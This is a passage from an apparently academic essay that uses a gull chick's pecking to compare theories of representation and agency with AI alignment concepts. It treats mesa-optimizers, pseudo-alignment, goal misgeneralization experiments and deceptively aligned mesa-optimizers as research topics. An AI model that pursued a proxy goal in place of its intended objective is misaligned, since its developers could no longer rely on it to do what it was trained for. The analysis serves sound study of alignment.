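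The directive half involves a similar choice. In Millikan's theory, a state directs whatever it has the function of getting its user to bring about. For the hen's chicks, this includes eating. If the gull chick's state directs it to peck and eat, pecking a stick doesn't fulfill the instruction. If the state directs it only to peck, the chick can fulfill the instruction by pecking a stick while being wrong about what the stick is. A false description with a fulfilled instruction fits neither the target reading nor the cue reading as first stated. The chick would behave the same way whichever contents are right, so no pattern of pecks could show which are. The choice depends on the theory of representation, and so on the dispute between Millikan and Neander.

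Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the pushmi-pullyu category is too broad to pick out simple creatures. On the standard version of teleosemantics, whatever uses a representation must have the function of bringing about some effect. If a representation directs its user to bring about that effect, every representation directs something. Human beliefs would then be pushmi-pullyu states too, and the label would not distinguish a hatchling from an older chick with separate beliefs and desires. The two can still be distinguished by whether they can combine one state with others to reach a new response.

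Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's brain that leads to grasping qualifies, because it can produce different finger and arm movements to suit the object. A nerve cell that can only make a muscle contract does not qualify, because it merely triggers the contraction. By this standard, a state in the chick that can produce only a peck represents no outcome. If the same state could also make the chick stretch, step closer or walk round a sibling to get at the bill, it would represent reaching the bill.

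Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Lewis would reach almost the opposite verdict. They count a signal as an instruction when its receiver always responds in the same way, so the hatchling's fixed peck would make its inner state a clear example of an instruction. Ward answers that they assume the signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. A heartbeat always moves the blood in the same way, but it isn't an instruction to the blood.

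### Calculating whether a goal is worth assuming

An older chick may have separate beliefs and desires, and Bennett's way of finding out is to vary the circumstances. Suppose an animal gives an alarm call whenever it sees a dark patch in a clear sky. A rule linking the patch to the call explains this. If the animal also calls at certain smells, rustles and footprints, the observer needs a new rule for each. Eventually it is simpler to say that the animal calls when it has evidence of a predator. Bennett thinks this simplicity justifies saying that the animal believes a predator is near. A hatchling that pecks only at red, thin things doesn't need to be explained by beliefs, but an older chick that finds its parent by voice, appearance and nest site may well need to be.

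The philosopher Daniel Dennett bases his account of minds on a similar idea. Taking the *physical stance* towards something means predicting its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent and predicting its behaviour from what it ought to believe and want. On his view, a thing has beliefs and desires, roughly, if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it. A falling stone does not qualify, because saying that it wants to reach the ground would not explain its curved path, which Newton's laws already explain.

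Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation that compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A *device* follows a rule for what to do in each context, while an *agent* has a goal and does whatever best serves it, apart from occasional mistakes. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and G its probability if the system is an agent. If the system is equally likely to be either at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is an agent as G / (G + D).

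The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the possible goals are to reach one of the balloons. The calculation strongly favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and again when it turned whenever it met a wall. It favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1 when the triangle went directly to the magenta balloon. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach by any simple rule.

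Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact that could support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain why it is a borderline case. It can be described as a device that starts heating if the room is colder than the setting, or as an agent whose goal is to keep the room close to the setting, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

#### A worked example

Suppose a chick can either peck or hold back. An experimenter observes it five times in each of several contexts, such as a red stick, a white stick and a calling parent. Within each context, the chick does the same thing all five times. The experimenter considers four possible goals, all equally likely beforehand, and the chick's action is the better choice in every context under only one of them.

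If the chick is a device, it has a separate, unknown probability of pecking in each context, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Averaged over those values, the probability of five identical responses of the kind observed is 1/6. For *n* contexts, the probabilities multiply:

D = (1/6)ⁿ

If the chick is an agent, it has one unknown error rate for all contexts. Averaged over every possible error rate, the probability of making no mistakes in 5*n* responses is 1/(5*n* + 1). The goal that fits had a probability of 1/4 beforehand, so:

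G = 1 / (4(5*n* + 1))

| Contexts observed | D (device) | G (agent) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0417 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.0278 | 0.0227 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.0156 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0119 | 0.94 |

The device description needs a separate account of the animal's responses in each new context, while the agent description uses the same goal throughout and gets only slightly worse with each context added.

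These figures count only the goal that fits. The full formula also adds the scores of the other goals. Because it allows error rates of up to 100 per cent, it gives a surprisingly high score to any goal that the chick contradicted every time. A chick with such a goal would be the anti-greedy one again, always doing the opposite of what it wants. Leaving out this possibility is sensible, but it is another assumption that does not come from the behaviour.

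Repeating a test in the same context does not change the probability of an agent. After *k* identical responses, D is 1/(*k* + 1) and G is a quarter of that, so the probability is 0.20 whether the chick has pecked five times or five thousand. Many of the classic experiments counted hundreds of pecks at a handful of similar dummies, which amounts to very few contexts. Goethe's incubator chicks pecked 147 times, but only at two versions of one head. With so few contexts, the calculation gives little or no support for a goal, and this is not evidence that the chick lacks one.

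The number of contexts needed also depends on how many goals the observer considers and how they divide the contexts. With a hundred equally likely goals instead of four, the probability of an agent is 0.38 after four contexts and 0.75 after five. A red stick, a red pencil and a red shoe sole might count as three contexts, but they would be one context for a device whose rule depends only on whether something is red, and the advantage of assuming a goal would disappear.

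Even a high probability for "agent" doesn't settle whether the target reading or the cue reading is right. Suppose that "get food" and "peck something red" are both on the list, and that both call for what the chick did in every context. They then score the same, so the evidence supports them equally. Only a context in which they call for different actions could distinguish them.

Orseau and colleagues also mention AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of it chooses moves from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that part is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The calculation therefore favors the shorter description, whether or not anything inside the system compares outcomes. A chick with a large enough collection of well-adapted reflexes could be classified as an agent too. The result also depends on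 which goals are on the list. The triangle that followed the walls could not have been classified as an agent that wanted to avoid walls, because the only goals on the list were balloons. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) test a related measure on trained networks and point out that the original work covered only small grids.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

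The observer makes all these choices about goals and contexts. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency requires such choices. They start from four conditions for being an agent and argue that each requires a decision that the system itself does not settle. They call a set of these decisions a *reference frame*.

- **A boundary.** Someone has to decide where the system ends. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. An observer of gulls could draw the boundary around the chick, or around the chick and its parent together.
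- **Being the source of its own actions.** Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which causes the observer includes. The peck starts in the chick's brain, or in the experimenter's hand as it moves the dummy.
- **A goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every system, as the indifferent planner does.
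- **Adapting to what it senses.** A chick that pecks at red and ignores white changes its behaviour with the situation, or applies one unchanging rule, depending on what the observer counts as a change.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They suggest that observers might choose a frame by how well it helps them predict or explain what a system does, in the spirit of Dennett.

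Their argument is a problem for anyone who expects a single, observer-free answer to whether a hatchling is an agent, but much less of a problem for comparing readings of its behavior. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people on a train and people beside the track agree about whether the train hits the buffers. Similarly, observers who draw the boundary differently may disagree about whether to call a chick an agent, but they will agree about whether a full chick pecks less at the head that used to feed it.

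A more direct reply is that an investigator can look inside a system, while the argument about frames and the proof about planners both treat it as a source of outputs. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of one action that could come from opposite wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, meaning that she matches his bet, and the hand ends. She may want money and think she will win, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him take a large pot.

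Suppose an investigator could read the procedure in Alice's head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she is playing for money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below a half, she is trying to lose. The investigator could not tell which from her behaviour in this hand alone.

In a gull chick, an investigator would want to know what feeds into the mechanism that controls pecking. If signals about the results of earlier pecks never reach it, the chick is not pecking to achieve any outcome. The case for a food goal is much stronger if those signals do reach it and hunger acts on the chick's expectation of food, not just on how readily it pecks. Biologists have traced prey-catching in toads to particular cells, so such work on animals is possible in principle.

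Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's procedure works only if its parts mean what their names suggest, so that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" is about Bob's behaviour. Cells in a chick's brain have no labels, so an investigator might find a cell that fires at the sight of a bill and still not know whether it stands for a parent or for something red and thin. Millikan and Neander disagree on this question. Looking inside the brain is therefore better for telling a goal from a reflex than for deciding between the target reading and the cue reading. It could help with both if the same cell also fired at the parent's voice, because the cell could not then stand only for something red and thin.

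Some frame-dependence remains even when we look inside the brain. Ward's test asks whether a state can bring about an outcome through different behaviours, and an observer could count pecks at slightly different angles as different behaviours. Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation might determine which behaviours count as different, and admits that whether a state represents anything would then depend on that purpose.

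Not everyone accepts that an animal's inner mechanism settles what beliefs or goals it has. Bennett imagines an animal that behaves exactly as if it believed something, but researchers discover that thousands of separate mechanisms produce the behavior, each handling one input. He is sometimes inclined to say the animal still has the belief, on the view that having a belief just is behaving that way. Applied to goals, this view implies that no discovery about a chick's brain could show that its goal isn't real. The appeal to mechanism works only if, as Okasha is inclined to think, a real goal would be a state inside the animal that helps cause its behavior.

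### Experiments that separate the readings

A useful experiment puts the chick in a situation where the interpretations predict different actions. It also has to assume that the chick's wants don't change between training and test, and that the treatment changes only the want or belief it is meant to change. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that these assumptions are unavoidable. Like devaluation, the other tests below need chicks that have already eaten.

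In the first test, an experimenter feeds a chick from a model head that has the usual cue and a distinctive call, then removes the cue and keeps the call. A chick that still goes to the head has learned to find food without the cue. If the chick ignores the head, the result is less informative, because a chick that wants food may not have recognised the source.

The pedal test on a full chick is the right test of the cue without food, because every reading predicts a peck if the experimenter simply shows the chick the rod.

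In a detour test, the chick must turn away from something in order to reach it. This matters for Ward's condition, because a chick that walks round a screen is using a new behaviour to reach the same outcome. Putting the rod at one end and the head that has fed the chick, now without its cue, at the other helps show what that outcome is. Neither success nor failure is conclusive, since *Portia* spiders manage detours with a simple rule and chicks may fail for lack of skill.

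The devaluation test uses the fish head and the worm head, with a second group of chicks that fill up on worms. The last test uses two rods with different markings, one of which gives food when the chick pecks it. The experimenter has to show the rods equally often and swap which one gives food for half the chicks. A learned habit would also make a chick favour the rod that gives food, so the experimenter needs devaluation to tell a habit from a desire for food.

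| Experiment | Target reading (food as the goal) | Cue reading | Reflex reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food source without the cue:** a head that has fed the chick loses its cue but keeps its call | Still goes to the head, if it has learned the call | Ignores the head | Ignores the head |
| **Cue without food:** a full chick can press a pedal that shows it the rod | Does not keep pressing | Keeps pressing | Never learns to press |
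| **Detour:** a screen blocks the direct path, with the rod at one end and the head that has fed the chick, without its cue, at the other | Walks round to the head | Walks round to the rod | Pecks at the screen, or stops when it loses sight of the rod |
| **Devaluation:** the chick fills up on fish, then sees the fish head and the worm head, both empty | Pecks less at the fish head than at the worm head | Pecks equally at both | Pecks equally at both |
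| **Repeated unrewarded pecks:** one rod gives food and the other never does | Gradually stops pecking the barren rod | Keeps pecking both | Pecks both less as it gets used to them, with no difference between them |

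## Base and mesa objectives under each reading

The experiments in that table try to find out what a chick wants by changing its surroundings and watching what it does. Researchers who study trained AI systems have a similar problem, because a system can learn to do the right thing in training for the wrong reason. Several of them use natural selection as a model of how this happens. How their terms apply to the gull chick depends on the reading and on whose definitions one uses.

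### Objectives outside and inside a system

Programmers train a neural network by choosing an objective, which scores its performance, rather than by specifying what it should do in each situation. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, step by step to raise the score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what this process optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They call something an *optimizer* only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

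A learning algorithm may produce a network that is itself an optimizer. The algorithm is then called the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek prefix chosen as the opposite of "meta". The two optimizers can have different objectives.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Base objective | The criterion by which the base optimizer chooses among possible systems |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion by which a mesa-optimizer chooses among its possible outputs |
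| Behavioural objective | The objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize |
| Pseudo-alignment | Agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective on past training data, but not reliably in other conditions |

Everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, because an observer can always award one point for whatever the thing does and nothing for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy chick had this kind of objective. Only an optimizer has a mesa-objective, and only something with a mesa-objective can be pseudo-aligned. A bottle cap that leaks in the heat is defective, but it can't be pseudo-aligned because it isn't an optimizer.

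Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as a pair of equations, on the assumption that the mesa-optimizer does the best it can by its own objective:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters, π is its policy (what it does in each situation) and E is the average over the training situations. In the first equation, the base optimizer chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, a network with parameters θ chooses the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the base optimizer's choice only through the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives and the same behaviour in training get the same score on the base objective.

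Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the base objective is to have the lamp on. A network that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the lamp, not the press, which is a clue to the base objective, but choosing networks by their output does not use that clue. Likewise, pecking alone does not distinguish a chick that likes to peck from one that pecks for the meal that usually follows.

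### Whether a chick searches

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their terms with evolution. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and only follow *heuristics*, rules that evolution selected in advance. Humans have brains that search for ways to reach their goals, so they can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

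"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns in a footnote that evolution is more complicated than its analogy suggests and that the analogy probably won't survive close scrutiny. It offers the comparison as evocative and, to some extent, as proof that one optimizer can produce another. The warning applies more strongly to a gull chick than to a human, because it is not clear that the chick is a second optimizer.

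The blog post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) contrasts a hungry person with an imaginary insect that mates with anything that has a red dot on it, including the Japanese flag. The insect is only executing a behaviour that evolution gave it. Hunger leaves the details open, and the person works out that there is cheese in the fridge. The gull chick is like the insect on the reflex reading and more like the person on the other two, though with far fewer options to consider.

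Hubinger and colleagues put plants on one side and humans on the other, and say that animals with nervous systems *can* do some optimizing of their own. They also give a simple model of when this pays. Let P be the total optimization that the base optimizer can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Let N be the number of different situations the system will face, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer can spend its effort on ready-made rules, or it can build a system that does *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation, which costs *f(x)* bits to build. The optimization available in each situation is then:

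(P − f(x)) / N + x

The base optimizer has to divide its work on rules among all the situations, while the system can apply all its searching to whichever situation it is in. Suppose that P is 100 bits and that building each bit of searching takes ten of them, so a system can do at most ten bits of searching. With two situations, rules alone supply 50 bits for each, while a system built purely for searching supplies ten. With 50 situations, rules supply two bits for each and searching still supplies ten. In this example, searching supplies more than rules once there are more than ten situations.

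A hatchling in a colony faces little more than one situation, a parent's bill within reach, so under the model a rule would probably be enough. An older chick faces more situations, because it finds its parent by voice and appearance and learns the features of its nest site. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and nobody knows what *f* would be for a gull. The model does agree with what Hailman and Ross-Smith found, that pecking begins as a crude response and experience refines it.

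A chick could also have a goal without having a mesa-objective. On Hershberger's account, his domestic chicks compared the sight of the food cup with the sight they were trying to get, and moved according to the difference. A thermostat also compares two values and acts on the difference, without searching through options. Okasha might allow that such a chick has a goal, but it does not meet the search condition for an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' underlying worry is a system that pushes coherently towards something unsafe, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

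### The agent trained where every door was red

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with a hypothetical agent that learns from rewards in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that gave one point for reaching something red would produce the same scores. They then imagine putting the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent is robustly aligned if it goes to the blue doors and pseudo-aligned if it goes to the red objects. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to generalize at all.

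The agent may instead be looking for doors but have a door detector that fires at anything red. It would then mistake a red chair for a door and go to it. On the target reading, the gull makes the same kind of mistake.

| Agent | Its objective | What it takes a red chair for | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-seeker with a good detector | Reach a door | Something other than a door | Blue door |
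| Red-seeker | Reach something red | Something red, correctly | Red chair |
| Door-seeker whose detector fires on red | Reach a door | A door, wrongly | Red chair |

The red-seeker and the mistaken door-seeker behave alike in both the original mazes and the new ones, but the mistaken door-seeker has exactly the objective that the programmers wanted, so it is not pseudo-aligned. It is an aligned optimizer whose mistakes lead to bad outcomes, and Hubinger and colleagues mention such agents only to exclude them from *suboptimality alignment*, in which an agent with the wrong objective does well in training because it also makes mistakes. One of their examples of suboptimality alignment is a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist.

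If the agent reaches the red chair and finds no way through, then an agent that seeks doors and can learn has a reason to distrust its detector and look elsewhere. An agent that seeks red things has learned nothing relevant to its goal, and getting better at navigating will only help it reach red chairs faster. A gull chick that stopped pecking at a rod that gave no food, but kept pecking at one that did, would be behaving like the door-seeker.

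For a simple enough agent, however, the distinction may come down to labels. Suppose a program has one variable that switches on when the camera sees red, and one instruction that steers towards whatever switched it on. We could call the variable "door" and the program a mistaken door-seeker, or call the variable "red" and the program a red-seeker, without changing the computation. Requiring an optimizer to explicitly represent its objective doesn't settle the matter, because the question is what the representation is about. The label matters only if the variable is connected to other parts of the program. If the program predicted that it could walk through whatever it labelled "door", or used doors to plan a route to the next room, it would be treating a red chair as a door in a way that a red-seeker would not.

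Millikan and Neander's dispute about frogs and toads carries over to networks. On Millikan's method, the agent's state is about whatever it had to correspond to when acting on it earned a reward. That was a door, so the agent is a door-seeker with a bad detector. On Neander's, the state is about what the detector has the function of responding to, which is redness, so the agent is a red-seeker. Someone who applied Millikan's method to every trained system would find much less pseudo-alignment than Hubinger and colleagues expect, because a system's goals would usually turn out to be about whatever training rewarded, and the remaining failures would count as misperception. Two people could agree on everything a system does and how its parts connect, and still disagree about whether it has the wrong goal.

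Some planning agents have a problem much like the mistaken door-seeker's. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) studied agents that use a generative model to propose future states and then plan how to reach them. Some of the proposed targets are permanently or temporarily unreachable. Most of these agents pursue such targets without checking whether they are feasible, and often act erratically in doing so. Zhao trained a separate evaluator to estimate whether a target is feasible, so that the agent can reject those that are not. This significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

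The evaluator succeeded by correcting the agents' beliefs about their targets without changing their objective, which suggests that the beliefs were at fault. The parallel with the chick is loose, since Zhao's agents invent targets that do not exist, while the chick responds to a real stick. But an older chick that has learned to ignore sticks must have acquired something that serves the same function as the evaluator.

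### Three readings against three base objectives

To apply these terms to the chick, we also need a base objective. A trained network has a written one, but gulls do not. Hubinger and colleagues use inclusive fitness. Two other candidates are being fed, which is presumably how pecking contributes to fitness, and striking the parent's bill, which went with being fed in the colony. As with Fodor's frog, ancestral chicks that did better by one of these standards generally did better by the others. We therefore cannot tell from their history which one is the base objective.

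The table assumes that, on the target and cue readings, the chick searches among its options at least minimally, for instance by choosing whether to peck or wait. Without such search, the chick has no mesa-objective on any reading. Pecking the stick is a *goal error* if it achieves what the chick wants but fails by the base objective. It is a *capability failure* if the chick misperceives the stick and so fails to get what it wants.

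| | Base objective: inclusive fitness | Base objective: being fed | Base objective: striking the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target reading** | Mesa-objective: food. No match, since food is only one contributor to fitness. **Capability failure** | Mesa-objective: food. Match. **Capability failure** | Mesa-objective: food. No match, though food is usually found at a bill. **Capability failure** |
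| **Cue reading** | Mesa-objective: pecking red, thin, moving things. No match. **Goal error** | Mesa-objective: pecking red, thin, moving things. Match in the colony but not for sticks. **Goal error** |
| **Reflex reading** | No mesa-objective, so nothing to match. **Neither** | No mesa-objective, so nothing to match. **Neither** | No mesa-objective, so nothing to match. **Neither** |

Whether pecking the stick reveals a mismatch between the chick's goal and the base objective depends almost entirely on the reading. The choice of base objective affects whether the two match, but a chick with a mismatched goal can still peck the stick for a different reason. On the target reading, the chick wants food rather than fitness, but it pecks the stick because it misidentifies it. A fish with a hook in it would reveal the mismatch, since eating it would satisfy the chick's goal and might kill the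 chick.

The verdict is unstable only for the cue reading with "striking the bill" as the base objective, because in the colony pecks at bills were also pecks at red, thin, moving things. If selection favoured striking bills, a chick that strikes sticks has the wrong goal, but if it favoured striking red, thin, moving things, the chick has the right goal and its peck is not an error.

Under the cue reading, the chick's pseudo-alignment seems to fit what Hubinger and colleagues call *proxy alignment*, a general category in which one thing promotes both the base objective and the mesa-objective. It fits less well with the narrower *side-effect alignment*, in which pursuing the mesa-objective directly causes success on the base objective, as when a robot that likes sweeping dusty floors leaves them clean. If pecking red things made parents regurgitate, a chick that liked pecking them would get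 fed as a side effect. But Miller and Conover found that ring-billed gull parents offered food whether or not the chick could peck. Pecking and being fed would then go together because both depend on something else, such as the chick getting its beak to the parent's bill.

They also explain why a proxy might serve an animal better than the real objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much easier. In the same way, a hatchling that wanted red things would not need to know anything about regurgitation, because selection would already have linked red to food. This makes the cue reading plausible as a design, though a reflex would require even less of the hatchling.

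The peck in the bottom row still fails by the first two base objectives, and by the third if a stick does not count as a bill. The row is marked "Neither" because the chick has no goal that could be wrong and no belief about the stick that could be mistaken. Anyone who counts an over-sensitive trigger as bad perception could call the peck a capability failure instead.

### Fitness as an objective or as a measure

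There is a serious argument for leaving inclusive fitness out of the table. Suppose a breeder wants gulls that peck hard at red. She raises 50 chicks with a gene variant for hard pecking and 50 without it. She lets 40 of the hard peckers and 20 of the others breed, and each leaves two young that carry the same variant as their parent. The hard-pecking variant has a fitness of 1.6 (80 young from 50 birds) and the other has 0.8. The breeder was selecting for pecking, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly she favoured it. Any variant she favoured would have had the higher fitness.

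If hunger removed the same chicks, the calculation would be the same. On this argument, natural selection also selects for particular traits, and fitness measures the strength of the selection but is not its target. The favoured traits can change. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and dark moths became harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, the pale ones came back. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and displaces them, but once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit. Animals should therefore want the specific things that selection favoured, such as food and offspring, and they are not misaligned if they do not want fitness.

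The reply is that the favoured traits are not arbitrary. Moths darkened, and later lightened, because in each case the better hidden moths survived, so a single standard explains both changes. A breeder starts with a preference and uses it to choose which birds breed, whereas the moths' colour was decided by which of them survived. Targets also shift in machine learning. A program that learns Go by playing other programs may win with a trick against weak opponents, then lose with it once they learn to counter it, though the objective was always to win. The worry about misalignment does not depend on one fixed objective either. It needs only drives that had good results in one environment and persist in another where they do not.

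The reply seems right about how to explain the moths, and the argument seems right that fitness is a poor guide to what any particular animal wants. The dispute matters a good deal for people who use contraception, because they look badly misaligned if the base objective is fitness and much less so if it is a mixture of particular desires. It matters little for the peck at the stick, because the verdict is the same in every column of the table.

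### Definitions based on behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues' terms apply only to a system whose internal workings we know something about. Two later papers define a similar failure by a system's behavior.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games. In one, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but does badly because it appears to pursue a different reward. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

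Another of their experiments resembles the gull's choice between a stick and a bill. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The experimenters then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to follow either colour or shape. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Like the gull's pecks, the result shows which feature guides the agent, but not whether the agent had the goal of reaching something yellow or mistook the gem for the line.

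Part of the coin experiment examined the agents' internal workings. The agents had two components, an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going, so the actor was following a rule like "go right" rather than staying where the critic's estimates were highest. Anyone assigning this agent a single goal would have to choose between the actor's rule and the critic's values, and the same problem may arise with a chick's brain.

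Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to separate goal misgeneralization from a loss of competence. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. They tried this on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means the path is more probable under that description.

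| Path | Agent description (−log probability) | Device description (−log probability) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; takes the shortest route | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; takes the shortest route to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; wanders at random, and follows the memorised route if it stumbles on it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; takes the shortest route to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

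The calculation correctly picked out the wanderer as the only non-agent. But the researchers generated all four kinds of path to fit the descriptions, so the test shows that the formula can sort clear cases but doesn't establish whether it would sort a real network. They acknowledge that in large environments it is hard to draw up a useful list of goals and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

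Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term without requiring the system to be an agent. A system is *capable* of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if we can view the behaviour as achieving that goal well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in new conditions is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal instead. They state explicitly that the system needs no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue one.

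In Shah and colleagues' main example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it lost reward at each wrong sphere. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

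Shah and colleagues also apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to image classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using only wolf pictures with snow in them, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow. By the same reasoning, a door detector that fires on red has the goal of detecting red. But if that detector is part of an agent that looks for doors, the same fault is a mistake made in pursuing the right goal. Whether the goal is wrong therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, as Abel and colleagues would predict.

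### Classifying the chick

Under either of these behavioural definitions, we learn very little from testing a chick with only a stick. The chick will go unfed whatever it does, so its low reward isn't evidence that it is pursuing the wrong thing. The red-door example avoids this problem because the new mazes still have doors. For the gull, an experimenter would have to put the stick beside a head that provides food but lacks the usual cue, and see which the chick approached.

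If the chick goes to the rod, the next step under Langosco and colleagues' definition is to determine whether it behaves like an agent. In the worked example with four possible goals, a chick that responded consistently in two contexts was slightly more likely to be a device, and one that did so in three was more likely to be an agent. A hatchling that has faced a couple of dummies would therefore count as a device, and its peck as a failure of capability. One more test could change the classification without any change in the bird. Even if the chick counted as an agent, the definition would not distinguish a chick that wants red things from one that mistakes the rod for food, because it depends only on their movements.

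On Shah and colleagues' definition, even a pure reflex can count as goal misgeneralization. The pecks need only be consistent with some goal, and they are consistent with the goal of pecking red things. The chick must also be capable of getting fed when a rod is present. If its eyes and brain could never tell a rod from a bill, it is not capable, and the peck is a capability failure whatever the chick wants. If a few unrewarded pecks would teach it to ignore the rod, it was capable, and the peck is goal misgeneralization.

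| If the chick is really | Hubinger and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecking by reflex | No mesa-objective, so no pseudo-alignment | Capability failure, if its behaviour is simple enough to look like a device's | Goal misgeneralization if it could quickly learn to ignore the rod, otherwise capability failure |
| Seeking red things | Pseudo-aligned, if it searches among options | Goal misgeneralization, if its behaviour is varied enough to look like an agent's | The same |
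| Seeking food and mistaking the rod for it | Aligned with being fed, but mistaken about the rod | Goal misgeneralization, if its behaviour is varied enough to look like an agent's | The same |

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The behavioural definitions are useful for judging whether a system will do damage, since a robot that competently carries off red chairs is a nuisance whatever it believes they are. They are less useful for working out how to correct the system or predicting how it will behave once it knows more.

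Shah and colleagues' test is the easiest to carry out for the gull, because it depends on how quickly a chick learns. Ross-Smith found that naive chicks peck at a wide range of things and adjust quickly with experience, which suggests that many could soon learn to ignore a rod that gives no food. If so, a hatchling's peck at the rod is goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense, even if the hatchling has no goal.

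## Selection over generations and learning within a lifetime

Shah and colleagues' test is how quickly a chick would learn to ignore the rod, so it concerns learning within one lifetime. But selection over many generations produced the hatchling's peck before the chick had learned anything. Anyone who classifies that peck with terms meant for trained networks is treating selection as a kind of training. The two processes have very similar equations, but they use different information and run at very different speeds, and some critics think evolution corresponds to something other than training.

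### Two update rules

The biologist Russell Lande derived a standard equation for how selection changes a population's average traits. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, writes it as:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄(z̄)

- z̄ is the list of the population's average traits, such as how strongly the average hatchling pecks at red, and Δz̄ is the change in that list from one generation to the next.
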